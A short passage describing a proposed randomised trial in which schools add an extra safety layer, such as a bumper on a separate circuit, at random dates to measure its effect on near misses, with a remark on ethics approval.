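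A trial could then measure what an extra layer adds in daily use. All the schools would start with the same basic protection, and each would add the new layer, such as a bumper on a separate circuit, on a date chosen at random. Researchers would compare near misses per 1,000 encounters before and after each school added the layer. They could also allow for seasonal effects, such as wet floors in winter, by comparing schools that had added the layer with those still waiting. Every pupil would have at least the basic protection, so an ethics committee should find the trial easier to approve than one that removes a safeguard.
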